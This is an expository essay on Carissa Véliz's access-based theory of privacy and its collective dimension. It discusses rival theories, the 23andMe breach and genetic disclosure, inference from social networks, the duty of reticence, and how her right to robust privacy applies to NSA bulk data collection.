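# Carissa Véliz's theory of privacy as a collective and political matter

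## Véliz's definition of privacy and the theories it competes with

Carissa Véliz is a philosopher at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Her best-known claim is that privacy is a collective and political matter as well as a personal one. She argues that people who give away data about themselves also expose others, and that whoever gathers enough data about a society gains power over it. This claim builds on a definition of privacy that she developed earlier and that other philosophers dispute.

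Véliz's definition dates from her doctoral thesis, *On Privacy* (2017), which defined privacy as remaining "personally unaccessed" and gave a separate account of the right to it. The collective claims became prominent in essays from 2019. One of these, *The Internet and Privacy* (2019), warned that people who are careless with their own data also endanger family, flatmates, colleagues and strangers who resemble them. *Privacy Is Power* (2020) took the argument to policymakers and the public as a call to action. *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), an academic monograph, sets out the theory. It returns to the subject of the thesis, defends the definition against its rivals and adds an account of people's duties.

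Arguments about privacy often confuse three questions: what privacy is, what the right to privacy entitles a person to, and why privacy matters. A visit to a doctor shows how they differ. Suppose a patient describes a symptom that she would never mention at work. On Véliz's view, she has lost some privacy to the doctor, but the doctor has not violated her rights, and the loss was well worth it. Véliz calls her position a hybrid account because it defines privacy by what others actually access, while the right to privacy, which she calls a "right to robust privacy", covers more than actual access.

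### Personal information and personal space

Véliz's definition, on page 79 of the monograph, is that you have privacy to the extent that other people have not come to know your personal information and have not perceived your personal space. Privacy in this sense comes in degrees and is relative to particular people. For example, a man may have a lot of privacy from his employer and very little from his sister.

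In 2019, Véliz defined personal information as what people in a given society commonly want to keep to themselves and perhaps a few others they choose. She also includes anything a particular person is sensitive about and has taken steps to hide. Her example is someone so shy about their achievements that they keep them secret.

*In the Privacy of Our Streets* (Véliz, 2018) describes personal space as the "autotopos", a bubble around each person that grows or shrinks with the conventions of the place. Others enter it when they see, hear, smell or touch someone where by custom they should not, as in a toilet, or when they witness something that people usually want few or no witnesses to. A camera outside a bedroom window invades this space, but a trespasser on distant land that you own and have never visited does not. People also have this space in public, so if paramedics cut the clothes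 off a man hit by a car in the street, bystanders who photograph him invade his privacy, although he is in full public view.

Véliz uses the case of a peeping Tom to argue that privacy has two objects, whereas many philosophers recognize only information. Tom looks through Dana's bedroom window while she reads the newspaper. What he learns is trivial, and Dana does not mind his knowing it. But she minds being looked at, perhaps so much that she can no longer read, so the information cannot explain her reaction. Some philosophers would add a person's decisions as a third object and count interference with them as a loss of privacy too. Véliz resists this because "decisional privacy" is hard to tell apart from autonomy.

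### A conversation in a café

The main division in the field is between control theories, which hold that having privacy means controlling who gets one's information, and access theories, which hold that it means others do not in fact have that information. Hernández (2025), in *The Epistemology of Privacy*, a master's thesis that defends and amends Véliz's account, illustrates the difference with a conversation in a café. A woman willingly tells a friend something personal, and nobody else hears it. The question is whether she has lost any privacy.

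If a woman tells a friend something personal, a control theorist holds that she has not lost privacy, because she decided who would know. An access theorist holds that she has, because the friend now knows. If an eavesdropper at the next table also hears every word, the control theorist says she has lost privacy only to the eavesdropper, while the access theorist says she has lost it to both listeners.

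This seems to favor the control theory, since the eavesdropper did something wrong and the friend didn't, and a theory that counts them alike seems to miss what people care about. The objection is stronger if the eavesdropper planned ahead and brought a listening device. He then does something worse than a man who happened to sit nearby, yet both learn the same thing. Véliz answers that how someone obtained the information bears on whether he violated a right, but whether the woman lost privacy depends only on whether he has it. An access theory also accounts for the woman being more exposed than she was an hour ago, even to her friend, who may fall out with her or gossip. The control theorist's answer leaves this out.

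An access theory implies that close friends constantly lose privacy to each other and that a castaway on a desert island has complete privacy. Charles Fried, a control theorist, presented the castaway's privacy as an absurdity in 1968. But it is absurd only if privacy is always good to have, which is not part of an access theory.

### The rival theories

The modern debate usually starts in 1890, when the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote against reporters who used the new instant cameras. They treated the right to privacy as an instance of a wider "right to be let alone". Véliz joins earlier critics who held that being let alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. A man who shoves a stranger in the street has not let him alone but has learned nothing about him, and a spy with a telescope can invade someone's privacy without disturbing him.

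Alan Westin gave control theory its classic form in 1967, when he described privacy as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to determine when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. According to Mainz (2021), most contemporary theorists hold some version of this theory. Two kinds of case count against it as an account of privacy itself. Véliz argues that if Tom finds Dana's diary but does not open it, Dana has lost control of the diary without losing any privacy. People can also lose privacy while fully in control. Hernández imagines someone who posts her credit card details online to look rich and reckless.

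Control theorists have answers. Austin, in *Re-reading Westin*, points out that Westin's full view is much richer than the slogan. It describes four states of privacy (solitude, intimacy, anonymity and reserve) and the shifting balance people strike between these and social life. Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, defines privacy as a different kind of control, which he calls source control. *To Believe, or Not to Believe* (Munch and Mainz 2023) summarises the idea: a person has source control if her information does not flow to others, or if it does and she is the proper source of the flow. This handles the unread diary, because nothing has flowed from it. It does not help with the credit card, because the owner is the source and so, on Menges's theory, keeps her privacy while strangers copy down the number.

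Véliz's view seems stronger here, at least for her purposes. If people lose no privacy by disclosing information willingly, it is hard to describe a society whose members willingly give up most of their privacy. Control may still be the right idea for explaining what people are entitled to. Birnhack (2024), in *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*, takes privacy as control to mean that each person *should* be able to decide whether, when and how to disclose personal data. In *New book*, a summary of the monograph on an Oxford blog, Véliz likewise appeals to control to explain the right to privacy.

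Ruth Gavison's 1980 access theory is the closest rival to Véliz's. Both want a neutral concept of privacy, so that people can say someone has lost privacy before arguing about whether the loss was bad. But Gavison defined privacy as a limitation of others' access to a person, and even limited access can be enough for a loss of privacy. Someone who taps a telephone on a bad line and hears only every third word may still work out the whole conversation. Requiring that others be *unable* to access the information would turn the access theory into a control theory, because making information inaccessible is a way of controlling it. Véliz therefore requires only that others have not in fact accessed the information, whether or not they could. In her 2018 essay, she calls such information "unaccessed".

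Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity belongs to neither camp. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting that the information came from. A doctor may properly pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but passing it to the patient's employer breaches the norms of medicine, regardless of who controlled or accessed it along the way. According to Hernández, Véliz objects that the theory is too vague and too permissive with social norms. For example, if existing norms are the standard, pupils at a school that has always posted everyone's marks on the wall have no grounds for complaint.

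Nissenbaum's own statement of her aims weakens the first half of this criticism. Contextual integrity "is not proposed as a full definition of privacy", Nissenbaum (2007) wrote, but as a normative framework for evaluating flows of information, so it is not at fault for failing to say exactly what privacy is. On the charge of deference, she presents the framework as a way to interpret the moral and political importance of the changes that new technology brings. A defender can also insist that only *legitimate* norms count, though this reply depends heavily on what makes a norm legitimate.

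Véliz is also in a weak position to press the point about norms, because her own definition depends on them. What counts as personal information depends on what people in a society commonly wish to hide, and the boundary of personal space depends on convention. Hernández accepts that in a society free of discrimination, sexual orientation would cease to be personal information. More troublingly, if people became so used to surveillance that they stopped wanting to hide things, there would be less personal information to protect, apart from what individuals had taken steps to conceal. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, suggested that privacy was no longer a social norm, and Véliz replied that he had bought the four houses around his own. That is a good reply to a claim about what people want, but it doesn't remove this consequence of her definition. Kumar (2024), in *Véliz’s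 The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, complains that the book's emphasis on Western contexts limits its analysis. Because the definition depends on what different societies treat as personal, this criticism applies to it as well as to the choice of examples.

The two theories still differ in how they use norms. Véliz uses them to identify which matters are personal, while Nissenbaum uses them to judge whether a given flow of information was acceptable. A bad norm can therefore mislead Véliz about what is private, but under her theory it cannot by itself excuse the person who looked.

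Daniel Solove, an American legal scholar, doubts that privacy is a single thing that can be defined. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members of a group share overlapping features but no one feature is common to all. He replaces the definition with a taxonomy that connects the different aspects of privacy. Véliz objects that such an account cannot separate what concerns privacy from what does not. Without a common feature, it is unclear what reason there could be to exclude anything from the taxonomy.

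Solove's best reply is that a concept can be usable even if its instances share no common feature, and that the long record of failed definitions suggests privacy is such a concept. Koops and Galič's survey *Unity in Privacy Diversity* gives him some support. It finds that definitions which look incompatible share family resemblances and together form a more coherent picture than critics allow. Solove could add that Véliz's own definition joins two rather different things, knowing a fact and perceiving a body. Véliz saw this problem and answered that both are ways of being personally accessed, and that people have similar interests in being protected from both, from avoiding harm and ridicule to escaping the demands of company. A follower of Solove may think that these interests are themselves linked only by family resemblance. But Véliz has a test for disputed cases that Solove lacks, because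 on her definition there is no loss of privacy unless someone learned something personal or perceived someone's personal space.

### The man who thinks he is hallucinating

The test depends on what counts as access. For access to information, Véliz requires a true belief, so a false rumour does not cause a loss of privacy, though it can wrong its victim in other ways. She does not require the believer to have good grounds. Suppose a woman convinces herself by wishful thinking that her friend is pregnant, happens to be right, and tells everyone. Véliz counts this as a loss of privacy because the results are the same as if the friend's partner had let it slip.

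Hernández thinks this confuses losing privacy with suffering a wrong. If having the same results were enough, a false belief could also take away someone's privacy. If a computer model wrongly marks a woman as a benefits cheat and her employer and friends all act on it, she suffers what a guilty woman would suffer, yet nobody has found out anything about her. The example weakens Véliz's argument from results. It doesn't refute her verdict on the lucky guess, because she has independent grounds for requiring that the belief be true, but the verdict now needs some other support.

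Perception raises a harder problem. Munch and Mainz hold that people can lose privacy to someone who forms no belief at all. In their example a drunk man X-rays a woman's safe and sees a nude photograph of her inside. He knows that he often hallucinates when drunk, so he dismisses what he sees. He believes nothing new about her, but he has seen what she looks like naked, and Munch and Mainz conclude that privacy requires the absence of perception as well as the absence of warranted belief. (They call this the Hybrid View, which has nothing to do with Véliz's mixture of access and control.)

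Véliz's monograph contains a similar case, but there she leans toward the opposite conclusion. Kramer sees Elaine naked but thinks that he is hallucinating, or is too drunk to believe his eyes. Véliz writes that she tends to think Elaine has not lost privacy to him, because belief is important for privacy. In their review of the book, the two philosophers rightly call this puzzling. By the definition on page 79, sensory access to someone's personal space is enough for a loss of privacy, and Kramer had that access. Elaine could also reasonably complain that he had invaded her privacy, which is difficult to explain if she has lost none of it.

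The easiest fix is for Véliz to give up her verdict on Kramer, which she states only as an inclination. The alternative is to make belief a condition of sensory access as well, but that would weaken her reason for including personal space in the definition, since Dana's complaint against Tom was not about what he came to believe. Either change would leave Véliz's best-known arguments intact, because they concern data, and so personal information.

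### One person in relation to another

All these cases involve only two or three people. Dana has privacy with respect to Tom, and the woman in the café loses some to her friend. Hernández writes the definition out as a relation between a subject, another individual and a piece of information, with no term for a society. Westin did name groups among those who can claim privacy, though critics might take him for the more individualistic thinker.

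The collective part of Véliz's theory therefore comes from claims she adds to the definition in her 2019 essay, about how people lose privacy, what it is worth and who must protect it. She holds that people who expose themselves inevitably expose others, that a loss of privacy can harm citizens of a democracy even when nobody has taken their own data, and that privacy is an obligation as well as a right. None of these claims requires that a group have privacy of its own, and any of them could be false without undermining the definition.

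## A home DNA test: how one person's disclosure exposes others

In her 2019 essay, Véliz introduces collective privacy with the example of a home DNA test. A customer pays about £100, posts a saliva sample to a company and gives up some rights over her genetic data. In return, she gets a report on her health and ancestry. Véliz points out that the customer also gives away information about her relatives, who have not consented.

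Any two people share about 99.9 per cent of their DNA, and relatives share more of the remainder than strangers do. If a woman carries a variant of the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, her sister has about a one in two chance of carrying it too. A company that finds the variant in one woman therefore also learns about her sister's risk. Véliz asks what happens if a customer's grandchildren miss opportunities because of her test, if the police come to suspect a cousin, or if an authoritarian government uses DNA to find dissidents. She offers these as possibilities and gives no cases.

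Véliz also writes, mistakenly, that the customer's report has an average false-positive rate of about 40 per cent. The figure matches one in *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* by Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues (2018). They looked at 49 patients whose doctors had asked a clinical laboratory, Ambry Genetics, to check variants from a home test's raw data. (Raw data is the unprocessed readings that some companies let customers download, often with a warning that they are not for medical use.) Of 43 variants, the laboratory confirmed 26 and did not find the other 17, or 40 per cent. Doctors had chosen these variants for checking, and most were in cancer genes. The researchers also worked for Ambry, which sells this kind of test. According to *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (2021), many companies run extra checks on the results they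 report themselves, but the raw data includes thousands of rare variants that have had no such check. The 40 per cent therefore applies to a small set of doubtful findings and is a poor guide to the accuracy of the report that Véliz's customer receives.

Mistaken results still matter to Véliz's argument because they mislead people about relatives as well. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* (2019) describes Aoife, who got an ancestry test for Christmas and sent her raw data to an online interpretation service. The service reported a harmful BRCA1 variant. Her surgery was already scheduled when a hospital test showed that she did not have the variant. Until then, anyone who trusted the first result would have thought that any sister of hers was at risk too.

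### The breach at 23andMe

A breach at 23andMe, a large American testing company, shows how much customers' privacy can depend on their relatives, though not quite in the way Véliz described. Between April and September 2023, an intruder used passwords stolen from other websites to get into 18,222 customer accounts. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), those accounts gave the intruder personal information about nearly 7 million people, or about 382 others for each account entered. Those people made up almost half of the company's active customers.

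The ratio was so high because an optional feature called DNA Relatives matches customers who share DNA. An account using the feature could see the profiles of either 1,500 or 5,000 matches, depending on the subscription. For most victims, the intruder got only a profile, which could include a name, year of birth, location, ethnic origin and the share of DNA in common with the account's owner. 23andMe eventually said that the intruder had downloaded the raw DNA data of four people, a number that the regulators did not verify. But profiles can be dangerous too. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says that posts offering the data for sale suggested that the thief had targeted customers by racial and ethnic background.

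The people in the profiles had opted in to DNA Relatives, agreeing to be visible to their genetic matches but not to anyone who obtained a match's password. A customer with a strong password could lose privacy because a distant cousin had reused a weak one. Véliz's example concerns relatives who never took a test. The company's count of victims leaves such people out, although a stolen profile may well reveal something about them.

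Both regulators held the company responsible. 23andMe had made a second login step optional because it wanted the site to be easy to use. About 78 per cent of customers used neither this step nor a Google or Apple login, and the intruder got into no account that used either. The company also missed warnings in July 2023, when the intruder crashed the site by logging in to one account more than a million times in a day, and in August, when the security team dismissed as a hoax a message claiming the theft of 10 million customers' data. The ICO fined 23andMe £2.31 million in June 2025, and the company later agreed to pay $18 million to settle with 42 US attorneys general, as Maundrill (2026) reported in *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement*. These findings support Véliz's view that individual care is not enough, because a careful customer could not make her cousins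 use a second login step, whereas the company could have required it.

### How disclosures reach other people

"Interdependent privacy" is the general term for cases in which one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. In some of these cases, the data is about more than one person from the start, as with genes, a group photo or an exchange of messages. Someone who shares a whole conversation also shares what the other person said.

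People also hold data about others. Véliz may guard her phone number carefully, but a friend who gives an app access to his contacts gives the number away. Cambridge Analytica took some Facebook users' data in a similar way, through their friends. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, recall that a bug in 2013 revealed that Facebook was storing contact details about its users taken from other people's address books. Facebook's officials replied, correctly, that members had submitted the details voluntarily, but the details belonged to other people.

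Finally, a company can infer things about people from others who resemble them. DataEthics.eu's *Whose Privacy is it Anyway?*, an essay that builds on Véliz, describes a hypothetical woman whose mood-tracking app infers that she is probably depressed. People with a depressed parent or sibling are two to three times more likely to develop depression, so the company that owns the app has also learned that her brother is probably at higher risk. Similar inferences can be made about strangers who have enough in common.

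Solon Barocas and Karen Levy offer a different classification in *Privacy Dependencies* (2020). They distinguish dependence on people we have ties to, people we resemble and people we differ from. An example of the third is an office where everyone else volunteers a clean health record, so the one employee who withholds hers looks as if she has something to hide. They argue that these dependencies raise different moral concerns and need different legal remedies, which is a reason not to treat collective privacy as a single problem.

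Sarigol and colleagues tested whether data from a social network's members could be used to infer personal details about people outside it. They used 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a network that preceded Facebook, where many members had said whether they wanted to date men, women or both. Account numbers showed the order in which people had joined, so the researchers treated early joiners as members and later ones as outsiders. They assumed that between half and nine-tenths of members had shared their contact lists. They trained a program to predict members' sex and sexual orientation from their friends alone, applied it to the outsiders and compared the predictions with the outsiders' own profiles.

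The predictions improved as the network grew. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, growth from none of the population to all of it corresponded to a modest rise of 0.12 to 0.16. The rise was at least 0.3 for bisexual women and close to zero for lesbians. In a separate test on members whose orientation the researchers had hidden, openness by other members exposed gay men much more than straight men (0.24 against 0.02). The study gives no evidence that any company builds such profiles. All of its "outsiders" eventually joined the network, and people who never join may have fewer friends inside it and so be harder to predict.

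*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open language models notice the other people in shared data, using 97 invented situations involving, for example, group photos and AI-written meeting notes. Six of the models recognised more than 90 per cent of the time that the data concerned several people, but the correct answer was always yes. Seven scored below 74 per cent when they had to identify the other people affected. Human users may do better with prompting, since a 2022 study by Franz and Benlian, cited in the paper, found that people disclose less about others when they are more aware of the consequences.

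### Why people disclose too much

Economists call harm to relatives and strangers an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a deal. An example with invented numbers shows why it leads to too much disclosure. Ten cousins can each sell their genetic data to a company for £10. Selling costs the seller £4 in lost privacy, and it costs each of the other nine £1 because the company learns something about them too. Each cousin sells because she gains £10 and loses only £4 by doing so. But every sale does £13 of harm in total, so it leaves the family £3 worse off. Once all ten have sold, each is £3 worse off, having gained £10 but lost £4 through her own sale and £9 through the others'. A cousin who alone refused would do even worse, losing £9 and getting nothing.

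In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues add that the price of data also falls. When other people's disclosures have already revealed most of the information about someone, she has less left to protect. If nine cousins have sold their data, the tenth might lose only £1 worth of privacy by selling hers, and the company could buy it for £2. The low price may show only that her cousins have already given away most of her privacy, not that she doesn't care about it. In a model Dirk Bergemann and colleagues published the same year, a company that buys data to resell can also get it more cheaply because each person's data helps predict other people's behaviour.

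However, disclosure does not always harm the people it exposes. In Sun (2026), *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, a shop passes information about its customers to an insurer. The insurer can charge a price of 3, which only keen buyers will pay, or a price of 1, which everyone will pay. The higher price earns more only if the chance that a customer is keen is above one in three. Information about one customer changes the insurer's estimate of that chance for similar people who never dealt with the shop. If the estimate for one of them rises from 30 to 40 per cent, her price rises from 1 to 3, but if it falls from 40 to 30 per cent, her price drops from 3 to 1.

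Sun concludes that the best policy is to let each customer veto the use of someone else's record in setting her own price, rather than to leave the market free or limit data generally. This counts against Véliz's preference for collecting less, but only where the harm is a higher price. The model does not cover a cousin whom the police come to suspect. A veto also helps only people who know that a company is using a stranger's data to judge them.

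### Whether privacy is a public good

Véliz compares protecting privacy to fighting climate change, since both need collective action. But privacy is not, strictly speaking, a public good like clean air, which nobody can be kept from enjoying and which one person's use does not diminish. Some people can have privacy while others go without. For example, a government can watch one family and leave the neighbours alone, and a rich man can buy seclusion that his tenants cannot afford.

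A better candidate for a public good is a situation where nobody has enough data to predict what people have chosen not to disclose. Everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to create it, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. The benefits are still unequal, as the different results for gay and straight men on Friendster suggest. Some things that Véliz thinks privacy supports, such as frank debate and a working democracy, fit the definition better than privacy does. Her argument for collective action needs only these wider benefits, so it holds even if privacy is not strictly a public good.

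### When an inference is a loss of privacy

If a company correctly predicts that a customer's sister carries a BRCA1 variant without testing her, it is debatable whether she has lost privacy. On Véliz's view, she loses it once someone believes the prediction, because even a lucky guess is enough. Hernández also requires the belief to have "epistemic merit", such as good reasons or a reliable method behind it. Many inferences meet this requirement. For example, a nutritionist who hears what a friend eats every day diminishes his privacy by rightly concluding that he is likely to develop heart disease.

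The disagreement matters more for mass prediction than for a single lucky guess. A program that labelled people at random would still get some of them right. Véliz would have to say that each of those people loses privacy to anyone who believes the label. Hernández can deny this, which seems right, because a random label carries no information about them. But she then needs to say how reliable a method must be for a correct label to reduce someone's privacy.

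Often an insurer will only raise its estimate of the chance that she has the variant to one in two. Both theories can still treat this as a loss of privacy, because it is true, and personal, that she has an even chance of carrying it.

On Véliz's definition, false predictions take away no privacy, though they can put pressure on people to reveal the truth. In *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, Schneider (2025) imagines an employer who opens an employee's medical letter and reads a mistaken diagnosis of Covid. Schneider argues that it would be odd if someone who hacked a medical database violated the privacy only of patients whose diagnoses were accurate. She suggests that a false belief can diminish privacy if the believer had good grounds for it, and compares this to discrimination, which is still discrimination even if the victim does not belong to the group the discriminator has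 in mind.

A defender of Véliz can reply that the employer learned some true things, including that the employee took a test and that the letter gave a positive result. This reply is much weaker for relatives. If an insurer turned away Aoife's sister because of the false BRCA1 result, the true things it had learned would be mostly about Aoife. Véliz can say that the insurer treated the sister unfairly, but not that the sister lost privacy. That description seems reasonable, but it means that lost privacy is only part of the harm that disclosures do to others.

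Rival theorists also disagree about the DNA test. A control theorist would say the customer kept control of her own information while her relatives had no say over what her sample revealed about them. A pure access theorist would say the relatives lose privacy only when someone actually learns something about them. Nissenbaum, who understands privacy as contextual integrity, would ask whether the flow of genetic information from a family to a company, and then to an insurer or the police, follows the norms of the setting it came from.

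### The duty to keep one's own secrets

In *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, Véliz derives three practical duties. Under the duty of ignorance, people should not seek out others' personal information without good reason, and under the duty of silence, they should not pass on what they learn. The duty of reticence requires people to protect their own privacy for the common good. In the DNA case, an insurer should not seek out a relative's results, a cousin who hears about them should keep quiet, and the customer should think carefully before she buys the test.

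Reticence is the most controversial of these, because people usually assume they are free to give up their own privacy. Anita Allen, an American philosopher and legal scholar, argued in 2013 that people may have a duty to protect it, owed partly to themselves, since careless disclosure can damage their dignity and future opportunities. Véliz puts more weight on what we owe other people, and in 2019 she called defending privacy "a civic duty".

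An obvious objection is that one person's restraint changes very little, and the Friendster study supports it. Once about 30 per cent of members had stated their interests, it hardly mattered which members they were, so one more silent member would have protected almost nobody. Within a family, though, the first person to take a DNA test may reveal a lot that no company knew before. Véliz also replies that individual choices show companies and politicians that people care about privacy. But she accepts in the same essay that solutions based on individual control are "doomed to fail" and that privacy must be protected mainly through regulation.

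The duty is also hardest on people with the least choice. Someone who needs an app for work or a discount to pay the bills gives up more by refusing than a wealthy person does. 23andMe told the regulators that its customers tended to be older and less likely to have basic digital skills. It would be harsh to say such customers failed in a duty to their cousins by reusing a password when the company had chosen not to require anything safer.

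Sharing also has benefits. A woman who confirms that she carries a harmful BRCA1 variant should probably tell her sister, who could then have a test and perhaps avoid cancer. Her own interest in knowing counts too, as the DataEthics.eu essay says of the woman with the mood app. Véliz can allow for this, because in 2019 she warned only against exposing oneself *unnecessarily*. But the duty then gives little guidance until someone has decided which disclosures are necessary. It is most convincing where a disclosure is optional and affects a few identifiable people, and much less so as an answer to predictions based on data from millions of strangers.

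### Less data, or a say in its use

Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, starts from similar facts in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) but reaches a different political conclusion. She distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations among all the people the data helps describe. Much of the value and harm of data comes from the horizontal relations. Consent and payment therefore cannot settle whether collecting the data is fair, because they involve only the person who hands it over. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide what data to collect and for whose benefit.

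Viljoen's approach could mean collecting more data. A public health service might, for example, gather genetic data from a whole population to screen for inherited cancers. Véliz would generally prefer that less data existed, because whoever holds it, including a democratic government, may later misuse it. Viljoen takes the benefits of shared data more seriously, but her approach depends on institutions that stay trustworthy for as long as the data lasts.

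The bankruptcy of 23andMe in 2025 shows how hard that is to guarantee. Smalley (2026) reports in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* that the TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by the company's former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, bought the customers' saliva samples and genetic data. Under a settlement with California that still needed court approval in October 2026, customers keep the right to have their data deleted and their samples destroyed. A customer's sister who never took the test has no account to delete. Viljoen's proposal would give people like her a say in what the new owner does with the data, while Véliz's would have left the company with less data to sell.

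## The NSA's bulk collection: data held but never read

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting internet and mobile phone data from whole populations. The agencies stored it in bulk for analysts to search, but nobody looked at most of it. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the American senator Rand Paul condemned this as an invasion of privacy. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said the way the agency ran its programs protected Americans' privacy.

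Véliz's definition of privacy seems to support the director. By that definition, a woman whose emails sat unread on an NSA server lost no privacy, because nobody learned anything about her. Véliz can't reply that the agency's computers read the emails, because she argued in *On Privacy* that people do not lose privacy to algorithms.

Kevin Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends an access theory and accepts this consequence. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop, where a stranger picks it up and later returns it unopened. Like Dana, whose diary Tom found but did not open, he has lost control of the diary but has not lost any privacy. He concludes that the agencies likewise did not violate the privacy of people whose data they stored but never accessed. Macnish does not distinguish privacy from the right to privacy,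 and Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, take him to be speaking of both.

Macnish still thinks the collection was harmful. In another version of his story, the stranger has not read the diary but guesses from the owner's face that it contains a scandal, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner has lost no privacy, yet he is worse off than if she had read it and done nothing. Whoever holds such information can gain from using it while someone else is harmed, so the owner has good reason to feel vulnerable. If the holder is a state, people may stop protesting or speaking out. Macnish thinks critics of the NSA should focus on these harms and drop the complaint about privacy, which the agency can easily answer.

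Some of this harm depends on people suspecting that someone holds their data. Before Snowden, few of those affected knew about the collection, so it can hardly have frightened them into silence, although the risk of misuse already existed. Macnish leaves open whether a search by a machine counts as access. If it does, he says, the agencies violated privacy on a huge scale even on his own theory.

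### The right to robust privacy

Véliz's answer is the right to robust privacy, which requires others to respect a person's privacy both as things are and in relevant circumstances that might have arisen or may yet arise. She models this right on the account of freedom by Philip Pettit, a leading modern defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy.

In *Privacy in the Republic*, a thesis on what republicanism implies for privacy, Roberts (2019) explains how Pettit contrasts republicanism with liberalism. On the liberal view, as Pettit describes it, people are free if nobody interferes with them or threatens to. A slave whose kind master always lets him do as he likes would then be free. Republicans deny this, because the slave can do as he likes only while his master permits it. They call this condition domination. Véliz similarly holds that a company or agency that could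 open someone's file whenever it pleased does not respect her right to privacy merely by leaving the file closed.

Véliz's definitions, which Hernández sets out in detail, are narrower than the comparison, which taken alone would put anyone who happens to hold another person's secrets in the wrong. A person *violates* someone's right to privacy if he invades her privacy, tries to invade it, or "secures a position" from which he can invade it, intending to do so now, in the future or in some counterfactual circumstance. A person who has not invaded her privacy may still *fail to respect* the right, if only luck or laziness has stopped him or if he would be ready to invade it in other relevant circumstances. Someone who invades her privacy for a good enough reason *infringes* the right but does not violate it.

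Véliz illustrates these distinctions with a diary left at a friend's house. Suppose Anna leaves hers at Ben's. She keeps her privacy if he doesn't read it. But to respect her right to privacy, he must also be disposed not to read it even if he came to despise her, grew curious or could make money from it. If he would read it after a quarrel, he already fails to respect her right. He also fails if he didn't read it only because he never noticed it.

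If Ben copies Anna's diary so that he can read it if they ever fall out, he violates her right to privacy before reading any of it, because he has secured a position with the intention of invading her privacy. He also violates it if he tries to read the diary, whether or not he can make out the handwriting. But if the police learn that the diary contains information that would save a thousand lives, they may read it, which infringes Anna's right without violating it. Véliz counts circumstances as relevant only if the moral reasons for respecting privacy outweigh the reasons against, so Ben need not be disposed to keep the diary shut in such an emergency.

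On these definitions, the NSA violated the rights of people whose data it never read, because storing the data put it in a position to invade their privacy. An NSA employee who searched for a neighbour out of curiosity would violate the neighbour's right even if he found no record, because he tried to invade the neighbour's privacy. If he found a record and read it, he would violate the right by actually invading that privacy.

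Véliz's wording allows that the NSA can have intended to invade the privacy of millions of people even though it had no interest in them. An agency that stores everyone's messages to read any that later become interesting has a conditional intention about each person. The agency could answer that it intends to read messages only when it has a good enough reason, as the police do with the diary. Véliz therefore needs a further argument, and *On Privacy* argues that mass surveillance is a disproportionate, unnecessary and ineffective response to terrorism. Someone who believed that bulk collection regularly prevented attacks could accept all her definitions and still conclude that the NSA only infringed the right.

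### The neighbour's X-ray device

Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, agrees that the NSA may have violated people's right to privacy but thinks Véliz's explanation is too broad. He adapts the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 example of a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls. In Munch's version, Sophia buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda but never uses it. On Véliz's definition, Sophia has violated Miranda's right because she has put herself in a position to invade Miranda's privacy, intending to do so. Munch thinks, as Thomson did, that there is no violation until she uses the device.

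Hernández defends Véliz with the case of a neighbour who does point the device at the wall but finds that it is broken. He surely violates the right although he sees nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only successful spying violates the right. However, Sophia never tries to spy, and Munch can agree that a failed attempt is a violation.

Hernández also suggests that Munch may not want to treat privacy as robust in the way that republicans treat freedom. This seems to be the real disagreement. For a republican, Miranda is worse off from the day Sophia buys the device, because she now has privacy only as long as Sophia chooses not to use it. Munch could accept that and still hold that having the power to spy on someone is different from spying on her. Véliz might do better to claim only that Sophia fails to respect Miranda's right, at least if Sophia would still be ready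 to use the device, but Véliz would then have to change her definition of a violation.

Munch also finds it strange that the right to privacy would be a right to something other than privacy. Hernández replies with the example of a colleague who keeps asking you intrusive questions that you never answer. He learns nothing, so you keep your privacy, but he still violates your right to it. Any theory that accepts this conclusion must somehow distinguish losing privacy from having the right to privacy violated.

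Munch separates them by claiming that every violation of the right to privacy is a form of inquiry. To inquire, a person must want the answer to a question and take steps to get it, typically by gathering evidence. Someone who hides a camera in another person's house but never watches the footage has begun an inquiry without finishing it, and Munch says the same of the NSA. Sophia has only acquired the means to inquire. For Munch, inquiry is necessary for a violation, but which inquiries are wrong depends on other moral considerations.

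Munch's view suits the hidden camera better than bulk collection. Whoever hid the camera presumably wanted to know something about the man who lived there. The NSA had no particular question about most of the people whose data it stored. It collected the data so that it could ask questions later, which is rather like buying the X-ray device. Munch extends his view to people who take steps that *could* form part of an inquiry, to handle the case of a man who accidentally sees into a woman's house while playing with an X-ray machine. That extension would cover the NSA, but it would also cover Sophia's purchase, which could form part of an inquiry too.

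Munch's best reply is that stored emails are already evidence about the people who wrote them, whereas an unused device is not evidence about anyone. Véliz could use this distinction to condemn the NSA without condemning Sophia, by saying that a person secures a position only when he gets hold of someone's information.

### The confidant

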